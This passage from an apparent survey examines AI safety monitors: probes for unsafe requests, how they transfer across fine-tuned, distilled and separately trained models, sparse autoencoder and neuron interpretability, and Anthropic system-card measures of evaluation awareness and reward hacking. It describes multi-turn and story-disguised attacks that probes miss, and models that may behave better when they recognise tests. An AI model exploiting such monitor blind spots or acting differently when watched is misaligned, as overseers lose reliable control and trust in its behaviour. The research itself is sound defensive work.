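Distillation is a heavier kind of fine-tuning in which a developer trains one model on a stronger model's answers. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied them unchanged to two successors of each base model: a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled using 800,000 examples, and the original developer's chat model.

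The probes kept working. Their AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, a second set of prompts not used in training.

The activations had still moved considerably. Tsatsos drew a line in each model from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones, and this line had turned by 17° to 35° in the successors. If the safe and unsafe prompts formed two equally round clouds, a 30° turn would leave the old probe with cos 30°, or 87%, of the distance between them. That would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. The probes on the distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the distance, perhaps because part of the turn was in directions the probes ignore. The angle predicted the damage poorly, since the models with the largest turns lost almost nothing.

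Although Duan found large drops in nearly half of the fine-tuning cells, the two studies agree on XSTest prompts, which are also the source of Duan's refusal monitor, the most robust of the four. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each model, while Duan averaged over six layers. Tsatsos's result is encouraging for detectors of unsafe requests, but it provides little evidence about privacy monitors.

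Tsatsos also compared the probes with classifiers that see only the text, which don't become outdated when the model changes. XSTest is hard for such classifiers because it pairs prompts like "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?". The best text classifier, which looked at short sequences of letters, had an AUROC of 0.73 there, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for the probes. On OR-Bench it had 0.64, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the probes. The smallest lead, 0.03 for one model on OR-Bench, would hardly justify retesting the probe after every model update.

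The thresholds were less stable than the AUROC here too. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming-sounding OR-Bench prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

### When only the traffic changes

A threshold can fail when the traffic changes, even if the model stays the same. Tsatsos chose a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) set a threshold to flag 10% of harmless cases in a test of AI agents, but it flagged 14 of 75 new harmless cases (19%), which would have been very unlikely if the new cases had resembled the old ones. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that thresholds chosen on curated prompts can fail in the same way, because those prompts can differ a lot from what people type into a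 chatbot. The 1,000 stored prompts in Shire and Kim's repair are therefore useful only while they resemble the traffic.

Google DeepMind's work on Gemini is the most detailed study of a change in traffic. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyber probes on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones with an attack request hidden among whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

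Averaging token scores works badly on very long prompts. Suppose the 50 tokens of an attack score 4 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt whose average is above 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the attack.

Taking the highest token score instead can cause false flags on long prompts. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of being flagged.

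Kramár and colleagues tried several designs between these extremes. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in the average. MultiMax uses several sets of weights, takes the highest token score from each, and adds those scores together. They selected the rolling-window probe, which computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest average, much like Anthropic's 16-token window.

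| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 14% | 99% | 0.5% | 63% | 48% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 0% | 36% | 43% |
| MultiMax | 15% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 31% | 45% |
| Rolling-window probe | 9% | 3% | 1.2% | 26% | 42% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29% | 36% |
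| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 9% | 6% | 0.7% | 14% | 21% |

A test on short prompts would have shown no problem with the averaging probe. Training on long prompts solved the problem too, but was 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. An automated search through about 2,500 designs found probes that also relied on the highest-scoring tokens, and the final one missed 5% of the long attacks.

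### Asking a language model when the probe is unsure

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model. The combined system allows prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also did better than Flash. The margins of error were wide, so the exact ranking of the combinations is uncertain.

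Consulting Gemini helps only with prompts the probe is unsure about. The averaging probe gave long attacks about the same score as harmless code, so a system built on it would have allowed most of the attacks without consulting Gemini.

The last two columns of the table show that the new designs did not solve multi-turn or disguised attacks. In a multi-turn attack, a conversation starts innocently and becomes malicious over several messages. The rolling-window probe missed a quarter of these, although its training data included such conversations. For the disguised attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request as a natural part of a story, and the probe missed 42% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro also missed 34% of the disguised attacks when it served as the detector and read the text.

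Some designs caught more of these attacks but were unusable for other reasons. For example, a linear probe with a moving average missed 5% of the multi-turn attacks and 14% of the disguised ones, but it flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A developer who tested it only on attacks would have missed these false alarms and thought it the better monitor.

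## Can a monitor be carried over to a new model?

A probe often keeps much of its value when a developer fine-tunes its model, but it is useless in a separately trained one. Bakker and Louizos tested transfer between two separately trained open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Both have 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, so a probe trained on one can run on the other without adjustment. They trained probes on each model to detect unsafe answers and ran them on the other. The average AUROC was 0.50, the same as guessing.

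Training starts from random weights and doesn't fix which activations represent which concepts. A layer can represent "asks for an exploit" with any combination of its activations, as long as the later layers learn to use that combination. Two training runs therefore end up with different combinations for the same concept, even if the models behave alike.

In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained a small network several times from scratch to represent each image of a handwritten digit as two numbers, then plotted the results. The distances between images were about the same in every plot, but the coordinates differed, much as if the plot had been rotated.

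Models often differ in size too. Qwen3-4B has 2,560 activations per layer and Gemma-4-12B has 3,840, so a probe for the first has 1,280 too few weights to work on the second.

### Three ways to get a working probe

A developer who replaces a model can retrain the probe, rotate it to fit the new model, or use a probe that was built on distances from the start. The last two options depend on comparing both models' activations on the same texts, called anchors, which don't need labels.

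| Route | What the developer must have kept | What happens on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The labelled texts | Run the texts through it and train a new probe |
| Rotation | The old probe, the anchors and the old model's activations for them | Run the anchors through it and convert the probe's weights |
| Distances | The anchors and a probe trained on distances to them | Run the anchors through it and use the same probe |

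Retraining is the simplest. The old activations are worthless, but the texts are reusable, as GAVEL's example texts are.

### Rotating the old probe

If the new model arranges texts as the old one did, only turned, the developer can turn the probe by the same amount. Let aᵢ be the old model's activations for anchor i, and bᵢ the new model's, after subtracting each model's average over all the anchors. As in Duan's repair, the developer fits a matrix between the two models. Here it is the R that best turns the old activations into the new ones, by minimising

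Σ ‖R aᵢ − bᵢ‖², subject to RᵀR = I

The condition RᵀR = I means R can rotate or reflect the activations but not stretch them, so lengths and angles stay the same. Finding the best-fitting R under this condition is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem.

The rotation R that best maps each aᵢ to bᵢ can be computed exactly, and *Edeflip* (2025) uses this method to match English words with Yoruba ones. The method starts with the matrix M = Σ bᵢaᵢᵀ. Singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, gives M = USVᵀ. Leaving out the stretch S gives R = UVᵀ.

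The old probe scored a text as w·a, where w is the probe's weights and a is the old model's activation vector. The rotation R approximately maps a to b, the new model's activation vector for the same text. Rotating two vectors together preserves their dot product, so (Rw)·b is approximately equal to w·a. The developer therefore computes the new weights, Rw, only once.

Suppose both models have only two activations, and the new model's are the old model's rotated a quarter-turn anticlockwise. The anchors show this, because one moves from (2, 0) to (0, 2) and another from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). The old probe has weights (1, 1) and a threshold of 2. Rotating the probe the same way changes its weights to (−1, 1).

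| Text | Old model | Old probe's score there | New model | Old probe's score there | Rotated probe's score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack request | (2, 1) | 3 | (−1, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| Harmless question | (1, −2) | −1 | (2, 1) | 3 | −1 |

On the new model, the old probe misses the attack and flags the harmless question. The rotated probe gives both texts their original scores.

*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) rotates a model's activations for other languages onto those for English, and notes that a rotation loses no information because it is reversible. This holds only when both sides have the same number of activations, which *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists as a requirement of the standard method. For models of different widths, *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) uses a rectangular matrix that matches only the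 directions the two models share. The number of anchors is also a limit, because 600 anchors can determine at most 599 directions, and any part of the probe outside those directions is lost.

Real models differ by something close to a rotation. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) tested language models that had each learned a single language. After one rotation, an English item's closest French match was correct 98% of the time at the best layer.

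### Describing a text by its distances

Moschella and colleagues proposed avoiding each model's own coordinates altogether. Their method describes a text by how similar its activations are to those of each anchor, which they call a relative representation. Bakker and Louizos use the angle between the two sets of activations:

θᵢ(x) = arccos( φ(x)·φ(aᵢ) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(aᵢ)‖) )

Here φ(x) stands for the model's activations for text x, and aᵢ is now the anchor text itself. With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the model's size. The probe learns its weights on these angles.

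In the two-number example, the attack request is at 27° to the first anchor and 63° to the second in the old model. The harmless question is at 63° and 153°. All four angles are the same in the new model, so a probe trained on these angles needs no conversion.

Rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging the activations leaves the angles between them unchanged, but shifting the activations can change the angles. If the new model also added 10 to every activation, the attack request would be at (9, 12) and the first anchor at (10, 12), and the angle between them would shrink from 27° to 3°. Subtracting the average activations before measuring the angles removes such a shift.

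Bakker and Louizos join the activations of all layers into one long list before measuring the angles, so nobody has to match layers between models. The main practical drawback is that the developer has to plan ahead, because an ordinary probe already in use can be rotated but can't be turned into a probe on distances without retraining.

### How much accuracy survived

Bakker and Louizos tested their probes on three kinds of prediction. On trivia questions, the probes predicted which option the model would choose, or which option was correct. On safety, they predicted whether Llama Guard 3 would judge the model's own answer unsafe. On maths problems, they predicted from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether the final answer would be right.

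The last column below shows what percentage of the AUROC above 0.5 remained after transfer. For example, the figure for maths is (0.780 − 0.5) / (0.818 − 0.5) = 88%.

| What the probe predicts | AUROC of a probe trained on the same model | AUROC after transfer | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The option the model will choose | 0.998 | 0.994 | 99% |
| The correct option | 0.937 | 0.896 | 91% |
| Unsafe answers, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
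| Unsafe answers, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| A correct maths solution | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

The two safety rows average 85%, the source of the paper's headline that transferred probes keep "at least 85%".

These figures assume that a developer has several old models to choose from. For each new model, Bakker and Louizos had probes from three or five others and picked the one that had transferred best among those. A developer replacing its only monitored model has no such choice. With an average probe instead of the selected one, the share kept falls to 69% on BeaverTails, 84% on Toxic-chat and 79% on maths.

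Recall fell further than AUROC. Even with the selected probe, recall on BeaverTails dropped from 82% to 64% at a false positive rate of 10%, which is already far too high for a busy service.

Some transfers failed completely. The maths probes had an AUROC of only 0.52 on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on that model reached 0.79, so the information was present but the transferred probes didn't detect it. Transfer could also work in one direction and fail in the other. On a set of exam questions, a probe from a Llama model with one billion parameters scored 0.95 on a related model with 70 billion, while the reverse transfer was no better than guessing.

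Alpman and Altun (2026) studied rotation in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*. They tested all 30 ordered pairs of six models from four families, each with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Their anchors were 600 neutral sentences from a reading comprehension dataset. Most of their best results came from a simple probe whose weights are the average activations for one class minus the average for the other.

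| What the probe distinguishes | AUROC of a probe trained on the new model | AUROC after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Unsafe requests and safe ones that sound unsafe (XSTest) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| True and false answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Hard and easy maths problems (MATH-500) | 0.78 | 0.77 |

More elaborate probes transferred less well. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, had an average AUROC of 0.82 over the four tasks after rotation, compared with 0.88 for the simple probe. It transferred even less well when its settings were chosen for the best accuracy on the old model, because it relied on fine details that the new model didn't share. On TruthfulQA, giving one type of probe 300 training examples instead of 30 raised its AUROC on the old model from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered it after transfer from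 0.72 to 0.62. A developer's existing probe, tuned for its own model, may therefore transfer worse than the table suggests.

### Is rotation better than distances?

Alpman and Altun also ran Bakker and Louizos's distance-based method on their four tasks, and rotation performed clearly better. With logistic regression for both methods, the average AUROC was 0.82 for rotation and 0.71 for distances. On XSTest, at a false positive rate of about 5%, rotation detected 51% of the unsafe requests and distances detected 6%. With the simple probe for both methods, rotation detected 81% and distances detected 41%.

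The gap arose partly because activations in some layers and models are much larger than in others, so they dominate the angles. Rescaling each layer raised the AUROC for distances from 0.71 to 0.74. A poor reimplementation of the rival method is unlikely to explain the gap, since the distance probes worked well on the models they were trained on.

This 0.71 can't be compared with the 85% in the earlier paper because the tasks differ too much. Both studies used maths problems, but Bakker and Louizos predicted whether a model would solve them, while Alpman and Altun predicted whether they were hard. Bakker and Louizos's safety probes read the model's answer, while Alpman and Altun's read only the request.

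The anchors may matter more. Bakker and Louizos took theirs from the same dataset as the task, so a safety probe used distances to other safety prompts. In the head-to-head test, both methods had to use neutral sentences. A request for malware is probably far from every sentence about geography or history, so those distances may reveal little about the request. Rotation uses the anchors only to match the two models' coordinates, so neutral anchors should hurt it less. Alpman and Altun did try anchors from the tasks themselves, but with rotation, and the average AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.90.

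Rotation is therefore the better choice for a developer who has only neutral text or who already has an ordinary probe. It also takes less compute to run, because it needs one layer instead of all of them. It is unknown whether rotation would still perform much better if both methods had anchors from the task.

### Why a closer fit didn't help

A rotation is a rigid way to match two models. Alpman and Altun also tried more flexible maps, which can stretch and shrink activations. Some of these were small neural networks. In this comparison, each map converted the new model's activations into the old model's so that the old probe could read them. All the flexible maps reproduced the old model's activations more accurately than rotation did, but the probes transferred less well with them.

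With 20,000 anchors, a flexible linear map fitted by ridge regression explained 66% of the variation in the old model's activations, while rotation with the best overall scaling explained 41%. But rotation had the higher average AUROC, at 0.89 compared with 0.87 for ridge regression. Adding more anchors didn't close this gap, so a shortage of data wasn't the cause.

Ridge regression shrinks a direction more when the anchors vary less along it. In the simplest case, it multiplies each direction by v/(v + λ), where v is the variance of the anchors in that direction and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Suppose the anchors are neutral sentences that vary a lot by topic (v = 100) but little in harmful intent (v = 1), and λ is 5. The map then keeps 95% of the topic direction but only 17% of the harmful-intent direction.

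A probe might mostly measure intent but also pick up a little of the topic. Suppose attacks score 2 points higher than harmless requests, while differences in topic typically move the score by 0.5. After the map is applied, the gap between attacks and harmless requests falls to 0.33, but the effect of topic barely changes, to 0.48. The probe now measures topic more than intent, even though the map reproduces neutral sentences very well.

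Something similar happened in the real models. The quarter of directions with the most variation accounted for 97% of the variation among the neutral sentences, but about 40% of the maths probe's weight lay outside those directions. Ridge regression shrank the directions with less variation about seven times as much as the main ones. A rotation can't shrink any direction, so it kept the probe closer to the direction of a freshly trained probe.

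The difference in AUROC is only about 0.02, so the choice of map matters less than one might expect from this mechanism. Still, the finding rules out using the quality of the fit to judge whether a monitor will work.

Varying the anchors helped more than making the map more flexible. On a test of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions are used to take over a model, 600 anchors drawn from prose, code, dialogue and several languages raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.89. 5,000 sentences of prose raised it only to 0.85.

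### Labels about the text and labels about the model

The labels in all four of Alpman and Altun's main tasks depend only on the text. A request for ransomware, for example, gets the same label whichever model receives it. Other labels depend on what the model does. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to change its answer to agree with the user, and the same prompt may produce it in one model but not in another.

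Alpman and Altun tested sycophancy probes on 12 pairs of models. They labelled a prompt as positive if the model switched its answer to match the user's stated opinion. Logistic probes had an AUROC of 0.82 when trained on the new model and 0.62 when transferred. The simple probes had an AUROC of 0.78 when trained on the new model and 0.71 when transferred.

The two models reacted in the same way to 70% of the prompts in which the user's opinion contradicted what both would otherwise have said. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

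On these prompts, the simple probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.80. The old probe, applied to the old model, also predicted the new model's behaviour with an AUROC of 0.80. The rotation had therefore preserved the probe almost perfectly, but the probe still detected prompts that made the old model give in. On the full set of prompts, however, most of the simple probe's loss came from the rotation, so the models' different responses to the same prompts don't fully explain the drop.

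The evidence is limited to four models and 32 claims, and Bakker and Louizos's results complicate it. Their safety and maths labels also depended on each model's own output, yet those probes mostly transferred. The prompt probably determines much of the outcome in those tasks, since most models fail hard problems and rarely give unsafe answers to harmless questions. Their best result is harder to explain this way. Probes that predicted which option a model would choose transferred almost perfectly, even on questions the models often got wrong. Perhaps "about to answer A" is simple enough for every model to represent in a similar way, while giving in to a user is not.

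A behaviour label is a warning sign that the old probe may not work on the new model. A developer can check how serious the problem is by running both models on the same prompts and comparing their behaviour. If they often behave differently, the old probe is a poor guide to the new model.

When a developer retrains a monitor for a new model, a stored request for an exploit keeps its label as long as the category definition stays the same, but a stored example of sycophancy or deception needs a new one because its label records what the old model did. The developer can reuse the prompts, but has to run them through the new model and label its behaviour again. A program can compare the answers to check for sycophancy, while checking for deception may require someone to work out what information the model had.

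### What a transferred probe is worth

Alpman and Altun measured how many labelled examples it is worth to transfer a probe from an older model. They trained new probes on each new model with a few labelled examples and estimated how many examples these probes needed to match a rotated probe. They then repeated the comparison using an average of rotated probes from several older models, which improves accuracy without new labels.

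| Task | Labels needed to match one rotated probe | Labels needed to match an average of several |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and safe-sounding requests | 4 or fewer | 6 |
| Harmful and harmless requests | 19 | More than 64 |
| True and false answers | 21 | 27 |
| Hard and easy maths problems | 57 | More than 64 |

The estimates are rough (another run gave 28 labels for the second row and 13 for the third), but they are all small. One reviewer could label 57 requests in an afternoon. A developer that kept even a few hundred labelled texts can probably train a better probe than transfer would provide, and running those texts through the new model takes very little compute. Alpman and Altun themselves recommend retraining whenever the original texts are available.

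Transfer doesn't remove the need for labels either, because it can fail without warning. Bakker and Louizos checked whether agreement between two models' anchor distances predicted how well a probe would transfer. The correlation with AUROC was 0.15, with a margin of error that included zero. Without labelled cases, the developer of a maths monitor for GPT-OSS-20B would not have known that the monitor did no better than chance.

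The threshold also needs checking on suitable text. When Alpman and Altun set the threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from another dataset, the transferred probe flagged 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest. A probe trained on the new model did little better, at 27%. When they instead chose the threshold using some of the safe XSTest prompts, the transferred probe flagged 5% of the rest and caught 81% of the unsafe requests, compared with 86% for the new model's own probe.

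Rotation is most useful when the original training texts are deleted or unavailable. A company may have deleted its users' conversations for privacy reasons, or bought a probe from a vendor that won't share its training data. A rotated probe can then provide some protection from the first day, while reviewers label new cases. Those labels can later be used to adjust the rotated probe. When Alpman and Altun did this with up to 16 new labels, the adjusted probe clearly beat both the unadjusted one and a probe trained on the new labels alone in only one of the four tasks.

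## Are the concepts found inside a model stable enough to build a taxonomy on?

All the monitors discussed so far started from a category that people had written down. A developer could instead run an algorithm that finds recurring patterns in a model's activations without labels, then make a category out of each pattern that looks dangerous. This resembles literary warrant, with activations in place of books, and it might turn up dangers that nobody had thought to define. But two runs of the algorithm on the same model can produce quite different lists of patterns.

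### How a sparse autoencoder builds its list

The usual algorithm is the sparse autoencoder, and researchers call its large set of directions the "dictionary". The common TopK version rebuilds a list of activations x in two steps:

f = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder, W_enc, gives every feature in the dictionary a value. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder, W_dec, is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's value and adds up the results to get x̂, the rebuilt activations. The two b terms are constants. Training adjusts both matrices and the b terms to minimize the error, ‖x − x̂‖².

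Researchers, or an automated pipeline like the one behind Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, then name each feature after the texts that activate it most strongly. A feature that activates most strongly on texts about ransomware is named "ransomware", regardless of which texts activate it more weakly.

Training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so it doesn't settle which features are right. In the invented model with three activations, the SQL injection request was (2, 1, 0) and the Equifax question was (2, 0, 1). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) rebuilds both perfectly, and its first direction is the general "hacking" feature. A dictionary with the directions (0.89, 0.45, 0) and (0.89, 0, 0.45) also rebuilds both, using one feature for each, but it has no general hacking feature. A taxonomy based on the first dictionary would therefore have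 a broad hacking category that a taxonomy based on the second would lack.

The training texts also affect which features an autoencoder learns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, reconstruction alone can't separate them. For example, if every exploit request in the training texts came with a claim of authorisation, the autoencoder wouldn't need separate features for the two to reconstruct the data.

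### The same model, a different list

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. In autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of the open model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. If a developer had made each feature a category, repeating the training with a different seed would have eliminated most of the categories. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features should be treated as a useful way to break down the activations rather than a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

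Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that some features in larger dictionaries hold information that smaller dictionaries lack, while others are finer versions of features the smaller ones already had. The finer features were often combinations of concepts. One for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Unlike an expansion in Dewey, feature splitting doesn't guarantee that old labels stay correct. After a "malware" feature splits, someone has to run both dictionaries on the same texts to find out whether the pieces cover everything the old feature did.

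Developers who still want to use features would want to know which ones will recur. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders with different seeds at each of three values of k. They used Pythia-70m, a very small open model, and dictionaries of 8,192 features. They called a feature stable if both of the other runs had a feature pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

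| Features active at once (k) | Stable features |
|---|---|
| 64 | 64% |
| 128 | 56% |
| 256 | 3% |

The share of stable features therefore depends heavily on a setting the researcher chooses. Lim and colleagues also used the same training texts in the same order for every run, which probably made matches easier to find.

Lim and colleagues' main result is that data from a single run can be used to predict which features will recur. A classifier using six simple statistics had an AUROC of 0.87. The best single statistic, a feature's closeness to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary, had an AUROC of 0.82. Features in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts that every run has to cover, while isolated features may be accidents of the starting weights.

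How often a feature fires was a poor predictor, with an AUROC of 0.61. This is mildly good news for safety categories, many of which are rare. But Lim and colleagues left out any feature that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens, and a feature for nerve agents might not fire that often in ordinary text.

### What a rotation does and doesn't explain

Two dictionaries might contain the same features in rotated form. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes a similar argument, but about separately trained models. McCann took nine copies of Pythia-70m, each trained from a different random start, and used a dictionary from one copy to rebuild another's activations. This worked worse than always guessing the average activation. After a single rotation of the activations, the dictionary worked almost as well as it did on its own model.

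This can't recover the 70% of features missing in Paulo and Belrose's comparison, because their dictionaries describe the same model in the same coordinates. It suggests that a developer could use rotation to carry a list of features to a new model, as with a probe, though nobody has yet tried McCann's method on a model with more than 10 billion parameters.

McCann's work also casts doubt on the usual way of counting shared features, which is to compare their directions. By that measure, 98% of the features had a match in the other copy's dictionary, even though their own dictionary failed completely on that copy. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one of their own dictionaries as a check, no feature had a match above 0.7. If McCann's models really differ by a random rotation, something other than shared concepts must have produced the close matches, perhaps similar starting weights.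 A better test is whether matched features fire on the same words. Lim and colleagues' matched features passed this test, with a typical correlation of 0.90.

### The case for neurons

A dictionary is one model's description of another. The model being described also has its own units, called neurons, each of which outputs a single number. Researchers had largely given up on naming neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) mentions a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

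In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the apparent mixing of concepts in neurons was mostly a misreading. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative values separately in the open model Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and the remaining 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Many neurons that seemed to mix ideas had grown from one idea to the next. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the figures depend on what counts as one job.

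Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions of neurons on a larger scale in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. A language model that had read a neuron's description could tell passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test for a safety monitor, because random text contains few of the near misses that cause false flags.

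*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) examines what each neuron adds to the model's output. In its samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John", both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. An automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention John. So a neuron can have a simple function and still get an unhelpful name. This one would make a poor detector for cyber misuse whether it was named "John" or after the automated description.

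Critics have mostly questioned how far these findings extend. Tigges and colleagues reported that one model could ignore 92% of its neuron activity on each token with little loss of accuracy. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. A list that long is unreadable even if each neuron is easy to name. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the large AI companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished designs.

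### What a new basic unit would do to old lists

Building the taxonomy on neurons would solve the problem of random seeds, because a trained model has a fixed set of neurons and two teams studying it would at least be naming the same things.

A company with an existing list of autoencoder features would have to build a messy crosswalk between those features and neurons. A "security bypass" feature might correspond to dozens of neurons, most of which also contribute to other features. The company would have to run both lists on the same transcripts to see how its counts changed, as the American statisticians did with death certificates. It could not connect the old figures with the new for transcripts it had deleted or models it could no longer run.

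The new list would also be specific to one model. The "John" neuron is number 2,760 in layer 28, but the neuron at that position in a separately trained model has no particular connection with the name. Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that where a small model has a single neuron for cars, a larger one has many neurons for specific kinds of car. This is also feature splitting, but caused by the size of the model instead of the dictionary.

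The switch also wouldn't improve detection much for a developer who already has labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These neurons are most useful for a new category that has no labelled examples yet.

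### Four system cards in eight months

Anthropic publishes a long safety report, called a system card, with each major model. The 2026 cards show what happens to a list of internal concepts when the models and the research tools both change every few months.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes an autoencoder trained on a snapshot of that model. For monitoring, Anthropic first looked for features that matched concepts it had chosen in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). It then added other features that had stood out in individual transcripts.

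By June, Anthropic was monitoring with probes trained for chosen concepts, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards. The list of concepts was similar, with dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and evaluation awareness, but the detectors were new. The change fits the advice in the title of a 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026): "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts".

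Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is the easiest concept to track across the cards. It matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. All the figures below come from Anthropic's automated audits, in which another AI tests the model in invented scenarios.

| Model | How Anthropic looked for awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
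| Mythos Preview (April) | A tool that translates activations into short descriptions, applied where each reply begins | 7.6% of replies |
| Mythos 5 (June) | The same kind of tool on 300 tokens per transcript; probes; asking the model afterwards | High by all three methods, which often disagreed |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | An AI investigator with several tools, and a judge that scores each transcript from 1 to 10 | 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more |

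The first and last figures aren't directly comparable, because April's counts replies and November's counts whole transcripts. A plot of the two would show awareness rising almost sixfold in seven months. But the April card also reports some unspoken awareness in 29% of the separate conversations and in more than half of the full investigations, and November's 43% would be a fall from the latter. The definitions differ too. In November a transcript counted only if the awareness shaped "a substantive choice", while in April the description only had to mention a test.

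In the June card, the results depend heavily on the method even for a single model. Anthropic based some of its scenarios on real coding sessions to make them more convincing. The probes registered these scenarios as about as realistic as genuine work, but the other two methods still detected far more awareness in them than in genuine work. Across all the audits, the three measures had only small positive correlations with one another. Anthropic suggests that they may capture different kinds of awareness, or that some may be inaccurate.

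Anthropic also tested whether awareness affects behaviour, by weakening the directions that represent it and checking whether the model behaved worse. It used three directions in both April and June, but in June it replaced "test awareness" with "testing vs. conversation" and made the intervention a tenth as strong. A smaller effect in June could therefore be due to these changes rather than to the model.

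Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, has about four pages of white-box analyses, compared with more than 30 in April. The best comparison involving Mythos 5.1 came two months later, after Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the November card gives scores for earlier models alongside the 43%: 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This is much closer to double coding and makes a real increase plausible. Some doubt remains because the investigator's tools have to read each model's own activations and may work better on some models than on others. In the same post, cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

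### Finding a category that nobody had listed

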